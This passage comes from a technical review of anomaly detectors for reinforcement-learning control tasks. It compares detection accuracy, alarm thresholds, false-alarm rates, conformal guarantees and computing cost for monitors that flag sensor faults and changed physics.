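| Gradual drift (Acrobot) | 0.522 | 0.536 | 0.524 | 0.563 | 0.798 | 0.894 | 0.584 |
| Delayed observations (LunarLander) | 0.504 | 0.509 | 0.507 | 0.518 | 0.688 | 0.733 | 0.514 |
| Action-conditioned dynamics (Acrobot) | 0.501 | 0.507 | 0.502 | 0.512 | 0.565 | 0.622 | 0.490 |

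For most of the table, detectors that score single states work when a fault moves the readings into an unusual region. Window features work when a fault disturbs the order of the readings, and prediction error works when it changes how one state leads to the next. PEDM also detects faults from other rows, because a corrupted reading doesn't match the model's prediction either. Its LunarLander average implies a mean of 0.947 over sensor noise, dropped readings, shuffled readings, the regime switch and the stuck actuator.

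### Displaced, noisy and shuffled readings

The regime switch shifts all eight of the lander's readings at once, which suits the density methods. At a severity of 0.8, each reading shifts by 1.6 standard deviations. A shift of that size in one reading would be unremarkable, but if the readings were independent, all eight shifts would add about 20 to the squared Mahalanobis distance, which averages 8 on clean data with a standard deviation of 4.

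Sensor noise can leave each reading in its normal range, but window features detect it by measuring how much consecutive readings differ. Suppose a lander's altitude varies over a flight with a standard deviation of 0.5 but changes by only 0.01 per step. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 typically moves a reading by a fifth of its normal spread, which a detector that checks each altitude separately would miss. But the same noise gives the difference between consecutive readings a standard deviation of about 0.14, fourteen times the usual change.

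Dropped readings produce similar jumps, because each value falls to zero and comes back. Zero is often a plausible value. A landed craft, for example, has almost no height, speed or tilt, so dropping those readings changes little. But its leg flags should stay at 1, and a flag that switches repeatedly between 1 and 0 raises both the spread and the step-to-step differences.

Mittag and colleagues expected Mahalanobis distance to do well on displaced readings, and it did on the regime switch, but it did not lead on noise, dropout or shuffled readings. They suggest that distance computed with a single covariance matrix is less effective than window statistics for faults that are non-Gaussian or break correlations.

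A correlation break shuffles some variables across time. On LunarLander, window features reached 0.999 in the first study and 0.940 in the second, but they did worse on the other tasks where this fault qualified.

| Task | Mahalanobis | PEDM | Window features | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.600 | 0.932 | 0.940 | 0.390 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.816 | 0.943 | 0.794 | 0.481 |
| Ant | 0.788 | 0.880 | 0.819 | 0.368 |
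| Humanoid | 0.906 | 0.957 | 0.836 | 0.394 |
| Breakout | 0.898 | 0.881 | 0.787 | 0.394 |

The lander's readings change slowly, so shuffling them creates obvious jumps. A runner's joints swing back and forth quickly even in normal operation, so a detector that looks at each variable separately probably misses some of the disorder. But the joints move in close coordination during walking, and both Mahalanobis distance and PEDM can use that coordination.

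CUSUM scored below 0.5 on all five tasks, so it rated the shuffled readings as more normal than the clean ones. It adds up deviations that stay on one side of the average, and clean readings often stay on one side for a while. Shuffling mixes high values with low ones, so the sum stops growing. A monitor that used only CUSUM would raise fewer alarms once the fault began.

### Changed physics

The scaled-dynamics test on Acrobot is the clearest evidence for monitoring the effects of actions. PEDM scored 0.948 and a single dynamics model 0.868, while the autoencoder (0.539) and Mahalanobis distance (0.537) were close to chance. The fault exaggerates every movement of the pendulum, but the links still pass through familiar positions at familiar speeds, so only the transitions between states are abnormal.

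Ensemble disagreement, which never compares the models' predictions with the outcome, scored only 0.587.

The same fault is harder to detect on LunarLander, where PEDM scored 0.790 in the six-task study. It scored 0.927 in the first study at a severity of 0.8, and most of the difference may come from severity. Mittag and colleagues also tested PEDM at four weaker settings in the first study, and its average over all five was 0.791. The two studies chose their severities differently, so the close match is partly luck, but it shows that weaker faults could account for the whole drop.

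PEDM scores slightly lower on gradual drift (0.894 on Acrobot and 0.729 on LunarLander) than on abrupt changes. This is unsurprising because the physics is almost normal for the first few dozen steps, which are still labeled anomalous.

CUSUM scored 0.501 on LunarLander and 0.428 on Acrobot under gradual drift, although Mittag and colleagues had expected it to do well because it accumulates small changes. CUSUM can miss this drift because the drift affects the size of each movement and need not shift the average reading. If a pendulum swings wider to the left and to the right, its average angle stays the same, so a CUSUM on the angle doesn't accumulate any change. A CUSUM on prediction errors would track a quantity that rises with this fault, but neither study reports one.

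### Old readings and occasional faults

On LunarLander with delayed observations, every detector that scores only states was at or near chance except DEXTER+C, which scored slightly higher (0.570). PEDM reached 0.733 and the single model 0.688. Both, like ACTI, benefit from the mismatch between the old states and the newer recorded actions.

The advantage disappeared on Breakout, where PEDM scored 0.540 and the single model 0.493. An action in this game moves only a small paddle, so pairing a picture with the wrong action barely changes the prediction. DEXTER+C did best there, at 0.720, even though it ignores actions. Mittag and colleagues do not explain that result. Their two tests of delay therefore have different winners, which is weak evidence for recommending any detector for slow sensors.

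Action-conditioned dynamics look even harder to detect. This fault changes the physics only when the policy gives one particular command, and no detector scored above 0.645 on Acrobot. Some of the difficulty comes from the labels, which count every step after onset as anomalous, including steps when the fault does nothing.

Suppose the policy gives the affected command on a quarter of its steps. A detector that looks at one transition at a time can score those steps above all the clean ones, but the other three quarters may look entirely normal. Its AUROC is then

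0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625,

even though it has caught every step where the fault was active. In general, the limit is (1 + f)/2 for a fault that acts on a share f of the steps and leaves no trace on the others. Mittag and colleagues admitted this fault only where its condition held on 20 to 80 per cent of clean steps, so the limit could be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.90.

PEDM's 0.622 on Acrobot could therefore mean that it detects the perturbation well on a minority of steps. The Breakout results make this more plausible, because PEDM scored 0.600 and the single model 0.610, while ACTI reached 0.894. ACTI averages its score over 20 steps, so evidence from the affected steps carries over to the steps between them.

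Acrobot fits less well, because ACTI scored only 0.630 there. Averaging would have helped much more if the affected steps had stood out. They may not have because this version of the fault shrinks each movement. A slower pendulum may be easier to predict on the unaffected steps, which would lower their scores and cancel some of the rise on the affected ones. Separate scores for the affected steps would show whether the detectors miss the fault or the labelling is too demanding, but nobody has published them.

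### The stuck engine

Kernel density scored highest for a stuck actuator on LunarLander, at 0.919, and Mahalanobis distance scored 0.889. Mittag and colleagues explain that the fault soon carries the craft into states that do not occur in clean flights. The simple rule would predict that a dynamics model does best, because a stuck actuator changes the effect of a command.

Kernel density also benefits when the displacement lasts. Once a stuck engine has tipped the lander over, the attitude stays unusual at every later step. The prediction error, however, rises only on steps where the held action differs from the command. If the policy would have chosen the held action anyway on a quarter of the steps, the error does not rise on those steps. A one-step detector whose scores there look the same as clean ones is then limited to 0.875.

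Density methods depend on the policy failing to correct an actuator fault. In the CartPole experiment by Haider and colleagues, the policy corrected the fault, and density methods did no better than guessing. Because these methods need the fault to displace the machine, they don't suit an engineer who wants to detect it before that happens.

### Changed physics in a picture

Breakout reverses the Acrobot result. The table compares scaled dynamics on the three tasks where it qualified in the six-task study.

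| Detector | LunarLander | Acrobot | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.545 | 0.537 | 0.835 |
| Kernel density | 0.602 | 0.554 | 0.784 |
| Autoencoder | 0.589 | 0.539 | 0.812 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.536 | 0.587 | 0.843 |
| Prediction error of one model | 0.686 | 0.868 | 0.833 |
| PEDM | 0.790 | 0.948 | 0.727 |
| Window features | 0.723 | 0.621 | 0.917 |
| DEXTER | 0.737 | 0.766 | 0.874 |

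PEDM is the best of these eight detectors on LunarLander and Acrobot and the worst on Breakout. The fault is different on Breakout because it acts through the observations. Each pixel in this game is either 0 or 1, so if the fault multiplies a change from 0 to 1 by 2.2, the pixel gets a value that no clean frame contains. The 128 projected numbers that the detectors receive would then be unusual too, and a simple distance could detect the fault as if it were a displaced reading.

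That explains why the state detectors did well, but not why PEDM did poorly. Prediction error itself still works, since the single model scored 0.833. The problem may be PEDM's sampling. With 128 variables, hardly any of its sampled next states will be close on all of them at once, so every score includes a lot of sampling noise. PEDM did very well with Humanoid's 45 variables, so the number of variables cannot be the only cause.

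These results come from one random projection of one small game, so they provide little evidence of how the detectors would rank on camera images with a learned representation. They are still a good reason not to assume that a ranking on physical states also holds for images.

### Weak faults and strong faults

The choice of detector matters most when the perturbation is weak. ACTI averaged 0.923 across the four common perturbations and all six tasks at the lowest of the five severity levels, compared with 0.827 for PEDM, 0.809 for a single model and 0.780 for DEXTER. At the highest levels, ACTI's lead shrank to between 0.01 and 0.02, and DEXTER reached 0.962.

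Averaging over time would produce this pattern. Suppose a weak fault raises a detector's score by half a standard deviation, and errors are Gaussian and independent from step to step. A single step then gives an AUROC of 0.64. Averaging 20 steps makes the shift 4.5 times as large relative to the noise and raises the AUROC to 0.94. If a strong fault raises the score by three standard deviations, a single step already gives 0.98, so averaging can add at most 0.02. Real errors are correlated across steps, so the actual benefit is smaller.

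Weak perturbations reveal more about a detector's quality than severe ones, but they may matter less for safety. Nearly any transition model will do if the monitor only has to catch severe sensor faults. A monitor meant to catch wear early needs to be more sensitive, and it must also distinguish wear from harmless variation of about the same size.

### The claims for ensembles

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, like Sedlmeier and colleagues, favoured ensembles but compared them only with forms of dropout. In comparisons with a wider range of detectors, ensemble disagreement ranked fourth of eight and ninth of fifteen. It did not rank first on any perturbation in the LunarLander study or on any of those reported separately in the six-task study.

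On the four common faults, a single dynamics model's prediction error beat the ensemble's disagreement on all six tasks. Mittag and colleagues also report 15 other combinations of task and perturbation, and the single model won 13. The ensemble won the other two, scaled dynamics and gradual drift on Breakout, by 0.010 and 0.013.

This is consistent with the earlier experiments, which tested different faults. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro also kept only changes that made the policy fail. Those changes probably took the policy into unfamiliar states, which disagreement can detect. On the four common faults, disagreement scored above 0.9 on all three walking tasks, close to the autoencoder. The 2026 results do undermine the case for using disagreement to detect changed physics when the same models could supply a prediction error.

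### The claims for DEXTER

Nasvytis and colleagues made two claims for DEXTER. The first is that it detects time-correlated noise, on which PEDM performs close to chance. Neither 2026 comparison includes such noise, so the only evidence for this claim comes from the original tests and from Aljaafari and colleagues, who used the same kinds of noise.

The second claim is that DEXTER is better than PEDM on minor disturbances and worse on severe ones. The six-task study suggests the opposite. DEXTER scored 0.780 to PEDM's 0.827 at the weakest level and did well at the strongest. But "minor" means different things in the two papers. Nasvytis and colleagues took their minor disturbances from Haider and colleagues, who changed the physics by about 1 per cent. The weakest level in the six-task study produces about a fifth of the largest effect that Mittag and colleagues could achieve, and three of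 its four faults corrupt the sensors.

DEXTER outperformed PEDM on some tasks. For the common faults, it scored higher on LunarLander (0.907 against 0.885) and Breakout (0.838 against 0.805). DEXTER+C, which adds up the scores over time, led PEDM by 0.008 on both HalfCheetah and Ant. Of the 15 further combinations, DEXTER beat PEDM on only three, all on Breakout.

Shuffled readings are DEXTER's most surprising weakness, because its hundreds of time-series statistics should change when the readings are out of order. PEDM beat DEXTER on this fault in all five tasks, with the largest gap on Breakout (0.881 to 0.668). DEXTER scores each variable separately, so it cannot detect broken relationships between variables. When the fault shuffles only a few of Breakout's 128 variables, the normal scores of the others also dilute the signal.

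### Whether two detectors are better than one

The Acrobot and Breakout results are a good reason to combine detector families. On scaled dynamics, PEDM beat window features 0.948 to 0.621 on one task and lost 0.727 to 0.917 on the other. Nasvytis and colleagues had already proposed combining DEXTER with PEDM but left it to future work.

Combining scores gave no benefit on average in the one direct test in these studies. Mittag and colleagues added a second score to ACTI, with equal weight, to detect when a machine has moved into unfamiliar conditions where each step is still predictable. The second score is a Mahalanobis distance computed on the state and action together. The combination changed the mean AUROC by −0.001 (95 per cent interval −0.003 to 0.000) and raised alarms later.

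That average combines gains and losses. Adding the distance score to ACTI raised the AUROC on Acrobot from 0.951 to 0.966 but lowered it on HalfCheetah from 0.986 to 0.976. It also lowered the AUROC on LunarLander with scaled dynamics from 0.805 to 0.784, where the distance alone scored 0.520. The noise, dropped readings and regime switch in this test all disturb the transitions as well as the states, so ACTI already detected them and the distance score had little to add.

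A calculation shows why equal weighting is risky. It assumes two detectors whose clean scores are independent and Gaussian. Each has an AUROC of 0.90 on a fault it can detect, and the engineer accepts false alarms on 5 per cent of clean steps. The table gives the share of faulty steps that raise an alarm.

| Monitor | Only one detector responds to the fault | Both respond |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 57% or 5%, depending on which the engineer chose | 57% |
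| Sum of both scores | 36% | 82% |
| Alarm when either detector fires | 46% | 69% |

Adding the scores helps when both detectors respond to the same fault, but when only one responds, the other adds noise. In this example, the second detector needs an AUROC of at least 0.70 on a fault before the summed score outperforms the first detector alone. When the detectors cover different faults, separate alarms miss fewer detections than the summed score, even though each alarm needs a stricter threshold to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5 per cent. An engineer would use PEDM and a window detector together because they cover different faults, so the failure of one equally weighted sum is weak evidence against combining them.

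Better evidence supports combining signals within a family. DEEDEE gives an isolation forest two statistics from each window, the mean and a similarity, and Aljaafari and colleagues also tested each statistic alone. The pair beat the better single statistic in 33 of 44 settings, tied in 7 and lost in 4. This comparison is demanding because an engineer would not know in advance which statistic would do better. However, the gains were often tiny. With noise added to the true state, the pair won all 12 settings, nine of them by 0.01.

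*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* describes Sentinel, a monitor that similarly divides failure detection into two complementary categories instead of relying on a single score. Sentinel is designed to detect failures in policies that generate varied actions, which is a different problem from detecting a shift in the data.

The LunarLander study gives a rough estimate of how much choosing between detectors could help. If an engineer knew which fault was coming and picked the best of the eight detectors for it, the mean AUROC would be 0.893, only 0.019 above PEDM alone. Adding scores together could in principle do better, because two weak signals can make a stronger one. But for delayed observations, the other detectors have little signal to add. PEDM scored highest on that fault, at 0.697, while the window detector, which came second overall, scored 0.533.

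## Thresholds, false alarms, delay and computing cost

PEDM had the highest mean AUROC of the eight detectors on LunarLander, but it was the slowest to raise an alarm. Its mean delay was 271.9 steps, in episodes with 334 steps left after onset. Mittag and colleagues recorded a delay of 334 when a detector never raised an alarm, so PEDM's mean of exactly 334 under action-conditioned dynamics shows that it missed the fault in all twenty episodes. Under scaled dynamics its AUROC was 0.927, but its mean delay was still 297.3 steps.

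The likely cause is the threshold. Most detectors in that study set theirs at a high percentile of their clean scores, but PEDM's was the highest score on held-out clean data. Suppose a clean flight of 100 steps has 99 scores between 0 and 1 and a score of 10 at touchdown. If a fault raises the score at every step except touchdown to 5, the AUROC is about 0.99, yet none of those steps crosses the threshold of 10.

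In their later six-task study, Mittag and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of clean scores, and PEDM's average delay was 12.5 steps. The earlier test used different tasks, policies and severities as well as a different threshold. The later test also left out delayed observations and the three changes to the dynamics. In the earlier test, PEDM averaged 320 steps on the changes to the dynamics, but it still averaged about 233 steps on the other five perturbations, which include the four in the later test. The choice of perturbations therefore cannot explain most of the drop in delay.

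The shorter delay also brings false alarms, because a 95th-percentile threshold raises an alarm on about 5 per cent of clean steps. An alarm that fired at random on 5 per cent of steps would first fire 19 steps after onset on average, and the benchmark would count that as a detection. PEDM's 12.5-step delay may therefore reflect both quick detections of strong faults and chance alarms on weak ones. The same probably happened on LunarLander with delayed observations, where the window-features detector was the fastest, at 72.6 steps, although its AUROC was only 0.533.

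### False alarms per step and per episode

At a rate of 5 per cent per step, a clean 500-step episode produces 25 expected alarms. If the steps were independent, the chance of a clean episode without any alarm would be 0.95⁵⁰⁰, less than one in 100 billion. To limit false alarms to 5 per cent of episodes, the rate p per step would have to satisfy

1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.05,

which gives p ≈ 0.0001, or about 0.01 per cent.

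Real scores are not independent across steps, so the alarm rate per step does not determine the rate per episode. In flights of 500 steps, a rate of 5 per cent per step could come from 25 alarms around touchdown in every flight, or from alarms on all 500 steps in one flight out of twenty. The clean alarm rates in the six-task study, between 4.2 and 5.1 per cent of steps, are compatible with either pattern.

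False alarms are a worse problem for a machine that runs continuously. At an assumed 50 control steps per second, a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent per step means an average of 2.5 false alarms every second. Limiting them to one per day would require a rate of about one in 4.3 million steps. Twenty clean episodes of 500 steps contain only 10,000 scores, too few to find the threshold for that rate. Mittag and colleagues warn that false alarms can cause unnecessary shutdowns or lead operators to ignore the monitor.

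### Calibrating on episode maxima

An engineer can control the fraction of clean episodes that raise a false alarm by setting the threshold from the highest score in each clean episode, as DEXTER+C does with its sums. A clean episode raises a false alarm exactly when its highest score exceeds the threshold, so several alarms in the same episode count as one.

Conformal prediction gives this method a guarantee without assuming any particular distribution of scores. Suppose there are 20 calibration episodes and one new clean episode, all recorded under the same conditions. Each of the 21 is equally likely to contain the highest score, so the probability that the new episode's highest score exceeds all 20 calibration maxima is at most 1/21, or 4.8 per cent.

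In general, for n calibration episodes and a permitted false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest maximum, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

For n = 20 and α = 0.05, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 19.95, which rounds up to k = 20, so the threshold is the largest of the 20 maxima. A 5 per cent guarantee needs at least 19 episodes, and a 1 per cent guarantee needs at least 99. With fewer, k is larger than n and the formula gives no finite threshold.

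An ordinary percentile is less strict. With 20 maxima, most software would put the 95th percentile just above the second largest, and about 9 per cent of new clean episodes would exceed it. In the six-task study, DEXTER+C used the 95th percentile of the maxima from 20 clean episodes. It still raised alarms on 4.2 per cent of clean steps, probably because a cumulative sum that has crossed its threshold tends to stay above it for a long time.

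The conformal guarantee also holds only on average over the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. With a 5 per cent target and a single set of 20 calibration episodes, the true false-alarm rate has a 12 per cent chance of exceeding 10 per cent of episodes. With 99 calibration episodes, that chance falls to about 2.5 per cent.

PEDM's rule on LunarLander was close to this one. If its held-out data consisted of whole episodes, the highest clean score was also the largest of the episode maxima. Its long delay would then result largely from a threshold high enough to keep false alarms rare, and a looser threshold would shorten the delay but cause more false alarms. Lowering the peaks in the clean scores can reduce both, and ACTI's calibration at each time step is meant to do this.

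### Why single steps break the guarantee

The ranking argument requires the scores to be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally probable, as it is for independent draws from one distribution. Scores within an episode are not exchangeable, because touchdown always comes late and the lander moves so little between steps that consecutive scores are similar.

Suppose landing takes 10 per cent of a flight, half of the landing scores exceed the threshold, and no other clean score does. The overall false-alarm rate is then the intended 5 per cent, but the rate during landing is 50 per cent. The 10,000 calibration scores also contain much less information than 10,000 independent scores would, because they come from only 20 flights.

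Whole episodes are exchangeable if the policy is frozen, each episode starts afresh from the same range of conditions, and the machine does not change. Ordinary wear or a slowly draining battery breaks exchangeability. Even when episodes are exchangeable, the guarantee limits only false alarms. How often the monitor misses a fault depends on how the fault changes the scores, which cannot be determined from clean data.

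### A claimed guarantee of detection

Prashant and colleagues nevertheless claim a guarantee on detection. Their detector uses conditional variational autoencoders, which reconstruct the next state s₂ with the current state s₁ as an extra input. They do not receive the action, which the frozen policy chooses from s₁. The detector works as follows:

1. Train five of these autoencoders, from different random starting weights, on transitions from the training environment.
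2. Run the policy there for M more steps, record the reconstruction error of each autoencoder at every step, and sort all 5M errors from smallest to largest.
3. Choose a number δ between 0 and 1, and use the error at position 5Mδ in the sorted list as the threshold.
4. In deployment, compute five errors for each transition and raise an alarm only if none of them is below the threshold.

According to Prashant and colleagues, this guarantees that the detector catches a share 1 − δ of out-of-distribution transitions. For a 95 per cent guarantee, δ is 0.05, so the threshold is the 5th percentile of the clean errors, and about 95 per cent of clean errors also lie above it. The errors of all five autoencoders would exceed the threshold on 77 per cent (0.95⁵) of clean transitions if they were independent, and on 95 per cent if they always moved together. Prashant and colleagues concede that a high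 guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-positive rate, which they use the ensemble to reduce.

The calibration alone does not establish the detection rate, because the calibration data contain no shifted transitions. The claim also requires that a shift make reconstruction errors at least as large as they are on clean data. This assumption can fail because a frozen sensor may be easier to reconstruct than a moving one. Each autoencoder also receives s₂ itself as input, so it may copy an abnormal next state accurately.

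Even with that assumption, requiring all five errors to be high weakens the guarantee. Each autoencoder could miss a different 5 per cent of shifted transitions, so the guaranteed detection rate falls from 95 per cent to 75. The calibration errors also come from consecutive steps, and Prashant and colleagues do not discuss whether these errors are exchangeable.

The problem seems to come from a reversed scale. In the paper's general account of conformal prediction, a higher score means better agreement with known data, so cutting off the lowest share δ of scores limits how often the method rejects normal data. The paper's detector uses errors, where higher means worse agreement, but still takes its threshold from the same position in the sorted list. With δ = 0.95, the threshold would be an ordinary one that each autoencoder exceeds on 5 per cent of clean transitions, but the claimed detection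 rate would also be only 5 per cent.

Aljaafari and colleagues object that the method is sensitive to a badly specified model and to the quality of the reconstructions. This sensitivity affects detection but not a conformal limit on false alarms, because a poor model also makes larger errors on the calibration data, which raises the threshold accordingly.

The experiments covered four tasks, with 2,000 episodes per task: 1,000 in the unaltered environment, 500 with random perturbations of the actions, and 500 with random physical parameters. The table compares AUROCs for the two kinds of alteration.

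| Task | Changed parameters | Best rival | Perturbed actions | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.714 | 0.632 (PEDM) | 0.809 | 0.733 (DEXTER) |
| Ant | 0.860 | 0.853 (PEDM) | 0.768 | 0.829 (DEXTER) |
| Pendulum | 0.696 | 0.700 (PEDM) | 0.770 | 0.814 (DEXTER) |
| CartPole | 0.737 | 0.750 (DropConnect) | 0.757 | 0.779 (DEXTER) |

The new detector leads in only three of the eight comparisons, but it is more consistent than its rivals, and its average over the two alterations beats those of PEDM and DEXTER on every task. Some altered episodes differed little from the training conditions, which probably lowered every detector's score. In LunarLander, for example, gravity could take any value from −0.1 to −12, and the policy had trained at −10.

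Prashant and colleagues also tested whether the detector recognized rarely visited states in the unaltered environment, and it scored between 0.771 and 0.936. They suggest that reconstructing the state two steps ahead instead of one would make the detector more accurate but slower to detect a shift.

None of these results tests the guarantee, because AUROC does not depend on δ, and Prashant and colleagues do not report how often the detector caught shifts or raised false alarms at a chosen δ. The results support using reconstruction error to rank transitions, but not the claim that a user can set the detection rate in advance.

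### Tests that stay valid over a whole run

A threshold calibrated on 500-step episodes gives no false-alarm guarantee for a machine that runs for days. A conformal martingale is a test designed for such long runs. It works like a gambler betting against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. At each step, the monitor computes a p-value, which is the fraction of all scores so far, including the current one, that are at least as high as the current score. If the data are exchangeable and ties are broken at random, these p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

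The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it at each step by a bet such as 0.5/√p. This bet averages 1 when p is evenly spread, so the expected wealth never grows on clean data. By Ville's inequality, an alarm set at a wealth of 20 therefore has at most a 5 per cent chance of going off falsely over a run of any length. Four consecutive p-values of 0.05 multiply the wealth by 25, which is enough to trigger the alarm if the wealth was 1 beforehand.

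The classical sequential probability ratio test also accumulates evidence step by step. As Aljaafari and colleagues describe it, the test tracks how likely the data are under one hypothesis relative to another and stops when this ratio reaches either of two boundaries. Unlike a conformal martingale, the test requires a distribution for the faulty data, which an engineer rarely has.

Its weakness is that the wealth shrinks during normal operation. With the bet above, the logarithm of the wealth falls by about 0.19 per clean step, so after 166 clean steps the wealth is typically around e⁻³². If a fault then gave a p-value of 0.05 at every step, the wealth would take about 44 steps to reach 20, compared with four from a fresh start. An engineer can reset the wealth or stop it from falling below 1, as the cumulative-sum test does with its total, but the 5 per cent limit then no longer covers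 the whole run.

Dependence between steps is a more serious problem for controllers. A hard-to-predict landing produces a series of small p-values even on a flight without faults, and the bets on them multiply into a false alarm. Betting once per episode, on the episode's highest score, avoids this, but the monitor could then detect only faults that last several episodes.

The conformal braking monitor by Cai and Koutsoukos is the closest application described so far. Its alarm settings came from a search for a short detection delay, so its low false-alarm count is an experimental result and doesn't follow from Ville's inequality. Neither benchmark by Mittag and colleagues includes a conformal martingale, so a martingale's detection delay on their faults is unknown.

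### Catching 95 per cent of faulty steps

Researchers often compare detectors by their false-positive rate at 95 per cent detection. They lower the threshold until the detector flags 95 per cent of the anomalous steps, then measure the share of clean steps it flags. This method requires recordings of the fault, so it can't be used to set the threshold of a deployed monitor.

The table gives this rate and the average delay in both studies by Mittag and colleagues. Each delay is measured at the detector's own threshold, which was set on clean data. The last column gives the median scoring time across the six tasks.

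| Detector | False positives, LunarLander | False positives, six tasks | Delay in steps, LunarLander | Delay in steps, six tasks | Microseconds per transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | – | 12.8% | – | 11.1 | 1.7 |
| DEXTER | – | 20.6% | – | 46.4 | 18,439 |
| PEDM | 37.8% | 22.0% | 271.9 | 12.5 | 222 |
| Window features | 38.4% | 22.1% | 49.2 | 38.9 | 14 |
| Prediction error of one model | – | 24.0% | – | 11.8 | 0.6 |
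| DEXTER+C | – | 28.5% | – | 131.8 | 18,439 |
| Autoencoder | 66.8% | 32.9% | 130.3 | 30.7 | 0.6 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 64.2% | 34.5% | 131.6 | 27.1 | 2.9 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 74.3% | 38.5% | 108.9 | 53.1 | 0.04 |
| CUSUM on raw states | 80.6% | 50.5% | 145.5 | 182.5 | 2.6 |
| Kernel density | 60.9% | 60.8% | 163.1 | 47.2 | 38 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 74.2% | 82.9% | 261.6 | 225.3 | 15 |

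No detector is usable at this operating point. Even ACTI's 12.8 per cent would mean 64 false alarms in a clean 500-step episode.

A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms when its threshold is set to catch most faulty steps. Kernel density had an AUROC of 0.919 for the stuck actuator on LunarLander, but flagging 95 per cent of the faulty steps meant flagging 50.9 per cent of the clean ones. A small group of normal-looking faulty steps is enough to cause this. If 10 per cent of faulty steps have the same distribution of scores as clean steps, and the rest score higher than every clean step, the AUROC is 0.95. To flag 95 per cent of the faulty steps, the threshold must be low enough to flag half of the normal-looking ones, which means also flagging half of the clean steps.

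However, a detector can catch a fault without flagging 95 per cent of its steps. If it flags each faulty step independently with probability 0.2, it has an 89 per cent chance of raising an alarm within ten steps. The measure is useful for comparing how much the scores overlap, but it overstates the false-alarm rate needed to detect a lasting fault.

A fairer test would set every detector to the same false-alarm rate per episode and then compare delays and missed faults. The six-task comparison measures delays at nearly equal false-alarm rates per step, except for DEXTER+C, but at the same per-step rate, a detector whose false alarms cluster disrupts fewer episodes. The LunarLander comparison uses a stricter threshold for PEDM than for the other detectors, so its delays are weak evidence of which detector is inherently faster.

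### Fitting into the control loop

At an assumed 50 steps per second, the controller has 20 milliseconds for each step. PEDM's median scoring time of 222 microseconds is about 1 per cent of that, and its time on the slowest task, 1,211 microseconds, is 6 per cent. The autoencoder and Mahalanobis distance take almost no time. DEXTER's median of 18.4 milliseconds is 92 per cent of the interval, which leaves little time for the policy.

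DEXTER's running time depends heavily on the number of state variables, because it computes hundreds of statistics for each one. It needs about 4 milliseconds per transition on LunarLander, which has eight variables, and 117 milliseconds on Breakout, which has 128. On Breakout, it would fall behind a 50-hertz control loop unless it scored only every sixth step. Fitting DEXTER took between 2 and 100 minutes per task.

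For the other detectors at this frequency, the detection delay is far longer than the computation time. PEDM's delay of 12.5 steps is 0.25 seconds, and its delay of 271.9 steps on LunarLander is 5.4 seconds. Faster networks would barely change either delay, but a different threshold could change both.

Speed matters more in a loop that runs 1,000 times per second. By the published figures, PEDM would take 22 per cent of each 1-millisecond interval at its median speed and would miss the deadline on its slowest task. ACTI would use less than 1 per cent on every task. But Mittag and colleagues obtained these times by scoring complete saved trajectories and dividing by the number of transitions. A live monitor has to score each transition as it arrives, which usually takes longer per transition because it cannot process many at once. An engineer with a tight deadline would have to measure how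 long the slowest single step takes on the machine's own processor.

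## Whether an alarm predicts failure

The AUROCs in the detector comparisons measure how well a monitor detects a change. They don't show whether the change would have made the machine fail, which is usually what an operator wants to know. Researchers disagree about whether a monitor should report changes or predicted failures.

One view is that a monitor should flag every departure from training, because nobody has shown that the policy is competent there. Hodge and colleagues describe the safety case, a documented argument that a safety-critical system is safe enough in a stated environment. The monitor checks whether the assumptions behind that argument still hold. On this view, an alarm is correct even if the flight ends well, since a good outcome in untested conditions may be luck. This reasoning is strongest when the machine has left its operational design domain and weaker when conditions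 are merely rare in the training data, because the safety case may still cover them.

The opposing view is that a monitor should raise an alarm only when the task is at risk. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a drone whose policy is insensitive to colour and lighting. Its monitor should ignore changes in either but react to a denser field of obstacles. Mittag and colleagues warn that operators may learn to ignore a monitor that raises needless alarms.

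### Familiar and unfamiliar conditions

A policy can succeed or fail in both familiar and unfamiliar conditions, which gives four cases. The robot examples come from *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a study of robot arms that learn from human demonstrations.

| | The policy succeeds | The policy fails |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | A lander touches down on an ordinary flight | A robot arm drops a part that it has to place on a peg |
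| Unfamiliar conditions | A robot cleans up a spill with a green towel, having trained only with white and grey ones | The same robot fails to clean up the spill with the same green towel |

The green towel appears in both cells of the bottom row, so a measure of how unusual the towel looks can't separate the two outcomes. In the dropped-part example, a novelty detector may still raise an alarm once the part is lying somewhere it never lay in training, but by then the failure has already begun.

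Even a perfect novelty detector can therefore be a mediocre predictor of failure. Suppose 100 of 1,000 episodes take place in unfamiliar conditions and 30 of those fail, while 18 of the other 900 fail. A detector that recognizes unfamiliar conditions without error raises 100 alarms, 70 of them in episodes that succeed, and misses 18 of the 48 failures.

### Disturbances that do no harm

By the task-driven standard, a good monitor should raise no alarm for the minor disturbances that Haider and colleagues tested. The table gives each detector's average AUROC.

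| | CartPole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in reward | 0% | 0% | −1% | −1% |
| PEDM | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Single Gaussian | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Isolation forest | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Nearest neighbours, states | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Nearest neighbours, whole transitions | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
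| LSTM, states | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| LSTM, states and actions | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Recurrent quantile network | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

PEDM stays near 0.5 on all four tasks, so its scores hardly rise when a harmless disturbance begins. The very low values on CartPole and Pusher again reflect the unusual start of each episode.

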